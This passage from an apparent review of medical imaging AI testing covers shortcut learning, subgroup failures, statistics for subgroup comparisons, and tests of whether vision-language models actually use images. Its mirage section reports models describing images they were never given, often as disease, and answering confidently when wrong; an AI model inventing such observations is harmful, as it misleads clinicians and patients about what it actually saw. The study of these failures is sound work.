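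| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on internal tests. This is strong evidence that the models used the shortcut, because the researchers had changed little else. The drops in performance on the Indiana data are less certain, since each AUC there has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.09. Still, the models trained on the four unbalanced sets all did worse there than the model trained on the balanced set.

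### Covid-19 X-rays

A more extreme case arose in 2020, when many groups trained covid-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, as the RadEdit researchers later did on purpose. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset with both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain.

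DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on either dataset did badly on the other, with the AUC falling from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. The models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer, but its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive ones from several, in different years, and these differences apparently gave the models a shortcut.

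The drop could have had less worrying causes, and the researchers tested some of them. Performance also dropped for simpler networks. It dropped too for models scored only on positive patients whose X-rays showed signs of covid-19 to a radiologist, which makes it unlikely that the disease was just harder to see in the outside cases.

To find out which features the models used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the model's probability of covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. In the positive image, the swap lowered the odds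 of covid-19 by a factor of almost 300, but they had been so high that the model still gave a probability of about 99%. The marker was therefore a strong influence, though not the only one, in this pair of images, but a single pair can't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

These covid-19 models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told his university's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used them rarely or never, because they usually diagnose the disease with a laboratory test.

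A later model had a much lower internal score but performed about as well on outside data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the internal source, and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three outside collections. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity was 51% internally and 45% to 52% outside. A detector that misses about half of infected patients isn't much use, but the internal result had already shown this weakness.

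### Testing a model for shortcuts

One common test checks whether a simple classifier can identify the hospital from the model's embedding of an image, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes the diagnosis. The tester runs the model on images from several hospitals, trains the classifier on their embeddings and measures its accuracy on other patients. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is unlikely to be using the hospital as a shortcut. High accuracy shows that information about the hospital is available to the last layer, but not whether the layer uses it.

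A tester can also examine the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates positive from negative images with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts that someone has built a detector for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a broader tool, AutoQC, which screens large collections and flags images for manual review.

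Masking tests whether a model relies on a suspected region. The tester blacks out the marker and sees whether the answer changes, or hides the lungs and leaves everything else. A pneumonia model that still has an AUC well above 0.5 without the lungs must be using something outside them. However, a black rectangle may change the answer simply because it is unfamiliar to the model. Swapping in patches from real images avoids this problem, and swapping random patches of the same size, as in the covid-19 experiment, shows how much change to expect from any edit. The generators described in the section on altered images can make more complicated swaps.

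Masking everything except the lungs gives only partial protection against shortcuts. The Mount Sinai and NIH images differed in most regions, presumably including the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that outlined the lungs before classifying the image. Its results still suggested a bias from the source of the data.

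Evaluators can also balance the test set so that each hospital contributes the same proportion of diseased patients. Knowing the hospital then doesn't help to predict the diagnosis, so a model whose score falls sharply on the balanced set was probably using it. But balancing is impossible if one hospital supplied only positive cases. Training methods that make a model ignore the hospital also fail in that case, because the hospital and the disease are the same variable. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise every participating hospital to supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

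The easiest test is to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital and compare it with the pooled AUC. This requires no new images or training. In the pneumonia study, it would have shown that the pooled AUC of 0.931 overstated performance at each hospital, since the separate AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733.

### The medical centre in pathology models

Laboratories stain tissue with different chemicals and procedures, then scan the slides on different machines, so a slide's colours can reveal which laboratory it came from. Pathology foundation models turn small patches of a slide into embeddings, and other developers train diagnostic classifiers on top. If the embeddings encode the laboratory as well as the tissue, all of those classifiers could learn the same shortcut.

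De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and calculated a robustness index over the whole collection:

R = number of neighbours with the same cancer type / number of neighbours from the same centre

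A value above 1 means that cancer type affects the embeddings more than the medical centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

The researchers also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. If the centre didn't matter, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours for breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, should come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This links the centre to actual mistakes, which accuracy in identifying the centre can't do. But a neighbour-based classifier uses the whole embedding, and a trained one could learn to ignore the parts that describe the laboratory.

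A later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found the same weakness, and none of the models was fully robust. Combining stain colour standardisation with embedding correction did not remove the loss of performance between centres.

In 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, again tested 20 models, this time on 20,400 lymph node patches. Averaged over the centres, 91% to 100% of patches were traced to the right centre, depending on the model. Even a model trained on everyday photographs reached 91%. The differences between centres must be so plain that almost any good image model records them, so it is more useful to test whether they influence the model more than the biology does.

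Grisi and colleagues test whether models group each patch by tissue type or by centre. They compare a patch's distance to the nearest patches of the same tissue type from other centres with its distance to the nearest patches of the other tissue type from its own centre. In 13 of the 20 models, the typical patch lay closer to its own tissue type. But every model had patches that lay closer to the other tissue type from their own centre, from 9% of patches in GenBio-PathFM to 99% in Hibou-L. Models whose typical patch lay relatively closer to its own tissue type also lost less performance when the researchers gave classifiers a shortcut to learn. The measure ranks models almost exactly as the simple test of identifying the centre does, so its main benefit is showing which patches are at risk.

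The problem may be fixable. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten models further to make them less sensitive to differences in staining and scanners. On a later version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on most other tasks improved slightly. Before this training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches grouped mainly by source. Three hospitals that used the same scanner formed one cluster, which suggests that the scanner mattered more than other differences between hospitals. Afterwards, the patches grouped by whether they contained tumour, even though the extra training had included none of these hospitals. The original Phikon still scored low on the same patches, rising only from 0.01 to 0.24. The researchers work for a company that develops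 such models, so an independent test would be valuable.

A model can encode which centre an image came from and still diagnose correctly. The risk of error is greatest when the classifier's training data link the centre to the disease, for instance because one hospital sent mostly cancers. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, varied the stain and the scanner and found several foundation models robust to these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

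### Averages that hide weak subgroups

An outside dataset won't expose a shortcut that exists in every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks had AUCs of at least 0.94 even on outside images. If men have covid-19 more often than women in both the training and outside data, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass external validation. The chest drains mentioned in the section on altered images are a worse case, because doctors everywhere use them. To find such a shortcut, a tester has to measure the model's performance separately on patients who lack the feature.

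The overall score can easily hide them. Suppose a model detects 95% of the cases that make up nine tenths of a disease, and 45% of the rest:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

A developer would report a sensitivity of 90%, even though a patient in the smaller group would have less than a 50% chance of a correct diagnosis. A new version could detect 96% of the common cases and only 36% of the rare ones, and its overall sensitivity would still be 90%.

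Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for hidden strata, subgroups that the dataset's labels don't distinguish. They found large differences:

| Task and measure | All cases | Weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 98.1% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% |
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 98.1% | Cervical fractures, 91.1% |
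| Collapsed lung, AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain, 0.77 |
| Abnormal bones or joints, AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative disease, 0.76 |

The collapsed-lung result is the most worrying. The AUC was 0.94 when the image showed a drain, as it did in 80% of the test cases, but those patients were already being treated. The model was weakest on untreated patients, for whom a warning would have been most useful because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The poor result for degenerative disease matters less because the disease is rarely urgent, and the labels may partly explain the result. A radiologist's review found that only 60% of these cases had been labelled abnormal.

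The researchers found these groups in three ways. For the fractures and joints, a radiologist listed clinically meaningful subtypes and labelled the test images accordingly. This method gives clear answers but covers only the subtypes on the list. For the collapsed lungs, a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Such an audit can reveal unexpected problems, but a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for anyone to see the pattern.

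They also tried software that clusters the images of one diagnosis by the similarity of their embeddings, and compared the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist who looked at the two would probably have spotted the difference. For bones and joints, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a general problem with this approach. Training tends to make a network discard features that don't matter for its task, so an acquisition fault that harms performance may leave little trace in the embeddings.

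Patients are easiest to sort by recorded details such as age and sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always follow the details developers have. For example, a hospital database usually records a patient's sex but is much less likely to record whether a fracture was subtle.

### Sex, age, race and skin tone

The best-known evidence on under-served patients comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained chest X-ray models on large public collections and measured how often the models reported "no finding" for patients labelled as having an abnormality. This happened more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people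 on low incomes. Rates were higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the data could not establish the cause. The labels came from radiologists' reports, which may themselves be biased, and disease was more common in some groups than in others. Using a single threshold for every group can also produce a difference in detection rates. In the worked example from the section on calibration, diseased patients had an average score of 2 and the model detected 76% of them. If one group's disease is milder and its average score is 1.5, the same threshold detects 59%, even if the model scores everyone in the same way. That would still be a problem for the patients it misses, but changing the threshold might fix it without replacing the model.

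An experiment gives firmer evidence about causes. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the proportion of women in the training data of chest X-ray models and found that the models performed worse for a sex that was missing or scarce. More balanced data should help with that kind of gap, but not with gaps that have other causes, such as the larger hearts of young children described in the first section.

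The main test set for skin tone is Diverse Dermatology Images, which Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*. It contains 656 images with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. The researchers matched patients with light and dark skin on age, sex and type of diagnosis, so differences in case mix could not easily explain differences in scores. Three algorithms had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on light skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on dark skin, which is close to guessing. Dermatologists who judged the images also did worse on dark skin. Further training on some of the images closed the algorithms' gap, which suggests that missing training examples were a large part of the cause.

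The problem also affects programs that outline a lesion instead of diagnosing it. In a study by Benčević and colleagues, cited by Fahad and colleagues, overlap with the correct outline was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match.

A model that is fair to different patient groups at one hospital may not be fair at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, and confirmed that the models used demographic features as shortcuts. Training methods designed to correct this narrowed the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. The correction offsets the link between, say, age and disease in one hospital's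 data, but that link can differ at a hospital with older patients or different referral habits.

The models whose embeddings contained the least information about patients' demographic groups were often the fairest at new sites. A developer choosing between models without outside data could therefore use this as a guide, but a hospital still needs to check the model's performance on each group among its own patients.

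### Small groups and many comparisons

Companies and independent researchers seldom publish both the number of patients in each subgroup and the product's performance in it. Walston and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial products, and only 77 studies (14%) gave both figures. Many of the tuberculosis datasets were too small to compare performance between men and women.

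The arithmetic shows why. If a study measures sensitivities p₁ and p₂ in groups with n₁ and n₂ diseased patients, the 95% interval for the difference extends this far in each direction:

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Take a tuberculosis study with 40 infected men and 20 infected women, and a measured sensitivity of 90% in both. The interval runs from 16 percentage points in the men's favour to 16 in the women's. The authors could truthfully write that they found no significant difference between the sexes, and the product might still miss far more women than men. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 80%, a study needs

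n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

diseased patients in each group. The 139 that give an acceptable interval for overall sensitivity are not even enough for one of the two groups. Combinations are much harder. With two sexes, four age bands and four skin tones there are 32 groups, and 139 patients would put about four in each.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk. If a model works equally well for everyone and a researcher runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each is tested at the 0.25% level. Detecting the same ten-point difference then requires a larger sample, about 373 diseased patients per group.

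The size of the worst result can also mislead. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten groups, and the study includes 20 diseased patients from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured values will average about 79%. Software that searches for hidden strata makes many more comparisons, so the weakest cluster it finds will nearly always look worse than it is.

Researchers should name in advance a few groups in which they have a medical or technical reason to expect the AI to perform worse, and recruit enough patients with the disease from each. Other groups are also worth checking, provided that researchers treat a bad result as a suspicion to test on new patients. They should publish the counts for small groups too. Results from 20 women with tuberculosis prove little in one study, but ten such studies could be combined into an estimate based on 200 women.

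## Testing whether vision-language models use the image

Most of the models in the earlier sections receive only an image, so any shortcuts they use must come from the pixels. A vision-language model also receives text: a question, often a short case history, and in exams a list of possible answers. Any of these can reveal the answer. If the text describes a 68-year-old smoker who coughs up blood and the options include lung cancer, a model can answer correctly without using the X-ray. External validation doesn't solve this, because questions written at another hospital can also reveal the answer.

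Researchers test whether a model uses the image by changing the image and keeping the text the same. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares a model's answers under five conditions: the real image, a blank image, an image with its pixels shuffled, no image, and a similar-looking image from another case. If the answers stay the same, the model must be answering from the text.

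### Taking the image away

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six general models on quiz questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, another medical journal. Each question combines a short case description, one or more images and a list of answers. The models answered 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions with the images and again without them. Four of the models show the pattern:

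| Accuracy | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

The images added less than four percentage points to GPT-5's score on the JAMA questions, so that score mostly measures how well it handles text. Clinicians who rated the JAMA and NEJM questions also judged most of the JAMA ones solvable from the text alone. The NEJM questions depend more on the images, but GPT-5 still answered two thirds of them correctly without the images.

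GPT-4o might have lost almost 30 points on NEJM because it relied heavily on the images, because it refused to guess without them (a refusal counts as a wrong answer), or both. The size of the drop therefore depends on how much a model needs the image and how willing it is to answer without one.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text often asked only for the diagnosis. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Without the images, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the best behaviour when the image was missing.

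To find out where the extra correct guesses came from, the researchers replaced wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more options, reaching 20.0% with all four replaced. The original wrong options must therefore have carried information. They may hint at the kind of case, or let the model recognise a question from its training data, since many of these questions are online. With the image, the same replacements raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

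Another version replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which would be a sensible choice when the image is missing. GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. This is roughly the rise expected if the model ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other four options, which would raise the score for pure guessing from 20% to 25%. Gu and colleagues describe a rise in every model, but o3's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points.

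Shuffling the order of the answer options gave weaker evidence. After the shuffle, GPT-5's score fell 5.7 percentage points without the images, or ten questions out of 175, and rose 4.6 points with them. The researchers attribute the rise partly to chance, which could also explain much of the drop.

They also asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. They read a selection of the explanations and found that some described features that were not in the image, even when the final answer was correct. A convincing description of a scan is therefore poor evidence that the model used the scan.

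### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, summarise the image-removal test in one number:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

For GPT-5, the figures above give

JAMA: 82.9 / 86.6 = 96%

NEJM: 67.6 / 80.9 = 84%

175 NEJM questions that need the image: 37.7 / 66.3 = 57%

Asadi and colleagues calculated the score for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six collections of questions. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores for the individual collections ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

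These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because guessing alone gives a score well above zero. One of the medical collections, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that is 70% accurate with the images and flips a coin without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%, although it gets no help from the text. Subtracting the guessing rate from both figures corrects for this. For the 175 NEJM questions, the result is

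(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%

so the text accounts for a bit more than a third of what GPT-5 achieved beyond guessing.

Vision-language models can also describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues call these invented images mirages. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them with no image attached. Every model they tested described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

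The medical images that models invent tend to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a pathology slide and a heart tracing, 200 times each, without supplying any of them. Its common diagnoses included melanoma and heart attack. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, but a failed upload in hospital software could create the same situation. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than when other software called them directly.

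In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model that can't process images. It had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists. A model trained on ReXVQA's questions can therefore outscore radiologists without using the X-rays. The result doesn't reflect badly on the radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source.

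Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning such collections by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For MedXpertQA-MM, a collection of expert-level medical questions, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. For a microscopy collection, it left 240 of 1,042, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

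The cleaned scores understate the models' performance, and the researchers recommend using them only to compare the models involved. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions, so the method would discard about half of a flawless collection. It also keeps questions whose text points towards a wrong answer, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from guessing.

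Some designers of question collections check whether the image is needed by telling the model that it is missing and asking for a best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate under that instruction than when it received the question alone. A collection that passes this check may therefore still contain many questions that the model can answer from the text.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the loss function. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has an average cross-entropy penalty higher than the best possible model overall by exactly

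I(A; V | Q)

The most that reading the image can reduce a model's average penalty is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for 90% of the training images. A model that always gives "yes" a 90% probability has an average penalty of 0.33, while a model that reads every image perfectly has a penalty of 0. If the answers were evenly split, the difference would be 0.69, so the lopsided data more than halve the benefit of learning to read the image. Training data also rarely include a blank or mismatched image, so the loss does not discourage the model from answering when it gets one.

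Ahmed and colleagues tested adding such cases to the training data. They showed each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the model to decline the last three. Across ten base models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, which is also the most likely mix-up in a hospital. The training also caused the models to refuse some valid images. The rate of false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of one model that differed only in the random seed.

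This remedy may not address every cause. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models and suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in the text, and in the other it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. Cleaning the questions, however thoroughly, would not remove the second form. They present this as a hypothesis, and their labels for what counts as a mirage are approximate.

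### Swapping the image

A model may treat a missing image as a special case, for instance by refusing to answer. Substituting a different real image avoids this. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 NEJM questions, choosing each new image so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models rely on memorised links between images and answers, though they concede that the new images may have been harder to read. The result is more favourable to GPT-5 than this interpretation suggests. If GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it could have been right on at most the 16.7% of questions it had originally got wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it must have changed its answer to match the new image on at least a third of the questions.

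*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled version of this test. It covered eight systems with public weights: five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that received only the image. The 2,548 questions were yes-or-no, and most were about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia.

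The swap test used the questions about findings. For each one, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's in two ways. In a same-label swap, the new patient also has the finding, or also lacks it, so a correct answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the correct answer is reversed. Among the questions that a system originally answered correctly, they measured

UAR = share of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap

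OFR = share of answers that change after an opposite-label swap

and combined them into the swap specificity premium:

SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

For the medical model MedGemma, UAR was 76.1% and OFR was 53.5%, so

SSP = 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6

MedGemma changed 53.5% of its answers when it should have changed them all, and 23.9% when it should have changed none. Subtracting the second rate from the first matters because a model that changed its answers at random would also have a high OFR, but its premium would be zero. A perfect reader's premium would be 100. The premium also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the swapped-in X-rays, so MedGemma's sensitivity and specificity average about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

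| System | Accuracy, all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

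RAD-DINO's accuracy is calculated from only the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula because it excludes questions the model failed to answer under either swap.

LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The researchers ran a compressed version of Mistral, and the compression may have made it worse. Both models scored below MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an image.

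Accuracy depended heavily on the mix of questions. In one group of 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model MedGemma-27B-text, which tends to answer "yes", scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma. On the 1,976 questions that can't be answered without the image, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 63.4% for Gemma and 53.0% for the text-only model. All seven systems in the table behaved in the same general way on X-rays from a second hospital.

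The experiment also showed a weakness of testing models by removing the image. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the vision-language models that normally used the image either declined to answer or answered "no". Their accuracy on the questions they answered therefore equalled the share whose correct answer was "no", and didn't measure their ability. Gemma mostly declined to answer questions about the cat photograph because it showed no chest, which is what a hospital would want a model to do.

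A positive premium does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease itself. The replacement X-rays matched the originals only on the finding in question, so a model could rely on something that accompanies it, such as a chest drain or the appearance of a portable bedside X-ray. When the researchers counted only swaps between X-rays taken from the same direction, the premiums of the four systems that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all swaps. Part of their success may therefore have come from recognising the kind of X-ray, a known shortcut in image-only models.

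To check more directly, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. MedGemma changed 33.5% of its correct answers. It changed 15.3% when a black rectangle of the same size covered a comparable position elsewhere, so roughly half of the effect came from the rectangle itself and half from hiding the finding.

### Radiologists with the same X-rays

Radiologists don't depend entirely on the marked region either, so 33.5% is not as low as it sounds. When two radiologists looked at 100 of these X-rays with and without the black rectangle, one changed 38.4% of his or her correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. They could often infer the finding from what remained visible, and some of the marked regions were inaccurate. The vision-language models that used the image changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of theirs on the same cases.

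On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, the two radiologists were 86.0% and 82.0% accurate, while the eight systems were 50.0% to 73.0% accurate. The systems that used the image found about as many of the positive cases as the radiologists did, but they also answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the patients without the finding. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because they saw each X-ray at more than twice the width and height in pixels that the systems did.

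A second set of 80 cases shows how easily a reader study can give misleading results. The finding was present in all of them, so LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time, while the three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

A user can't tell from a model's confidence whether it used the image. In the systems that did use it, average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for those that did not. The gap ranged from about 2 percentage points for Gemma to more than 20 for RAD-DINO. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) challenged a model's answers to 60 questions from an Italian state exam. When the researchers expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 62.5% of its answers based on the real image and 51.8% of those based on a blank one. It held to the blank-image diagnoses at least as firmly, even though it had remarked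 on the blank image in 35 of the 60 cases.

### Hard cases without hints

Another approach is to write questions whose text contains no clues. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, collected 50 difficult cases from radiologists at several institutions and checked that the images were not already online. Each model received one image, without a case history or answer options, and had to give the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

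Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best model in August 2025, GPT-5, scored 30%. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report that by November the new model scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface. The test has only 50 cases, so 51% is not reliably different from the trainees' 45%. The improvement over GPT-5 is too large to dismiss, though, and text clues can't explain it because the test contained none.

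The group's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer includes a confidence rating from 0 to 4. At high confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

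A maximum of 2,000 for 200 cases implies ten points per case. A hypothetical model that answered 120 cases correctly and 80 wrongly, always at full confidence, would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 40 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800, more than any real model, with no more correct diagnoses. An answer at full confidence raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The laboratory found that several models would have scored much higher by answering less often, especially open and specialised medical ones, which attempted nearly every case.

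A year earlier, general models mostly failed to recognise difficult diagnoses. In RadLE 2.0, the best of them recognise nearly as many as radiologists do, and they still score lower mainly because they express as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. This overconfidence is dangerous if a patient consults the model alone, but less so if a radiologist checks every answer anyway.

### A specialist model for brain scans

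In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest external results for a vision-language model. They trained Neuro-VL on nearly a million head and brain scans from the University of Michigan's health system, then tested it on later patients there and on 24 public datasets with scans from 21 countries. It beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of 17 comparisons, by 15.9 percentage points on average. On children's scans, it was 89.2% accurate, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

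The developers had themselves found that early versions of the model changed their answers with the wording of the question and the options, so they trained the model to describe the findings on each scan before answering. Early versions also accepted false assumptions in a question. To counter this, the team paired questions about one patient with another patient's scan and trained the model to correct whatever did not match the scan.

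They tested the result with misleading prompts, which work like an image swap in reverse. The scan stays the same, the text points to a wrong answer, and the model can be right only by relying on the scan:

| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL correct | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, question assumes a disease and its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |
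| Brain tumour or stroke, prompt gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Brain tumour or stroke, prompt gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

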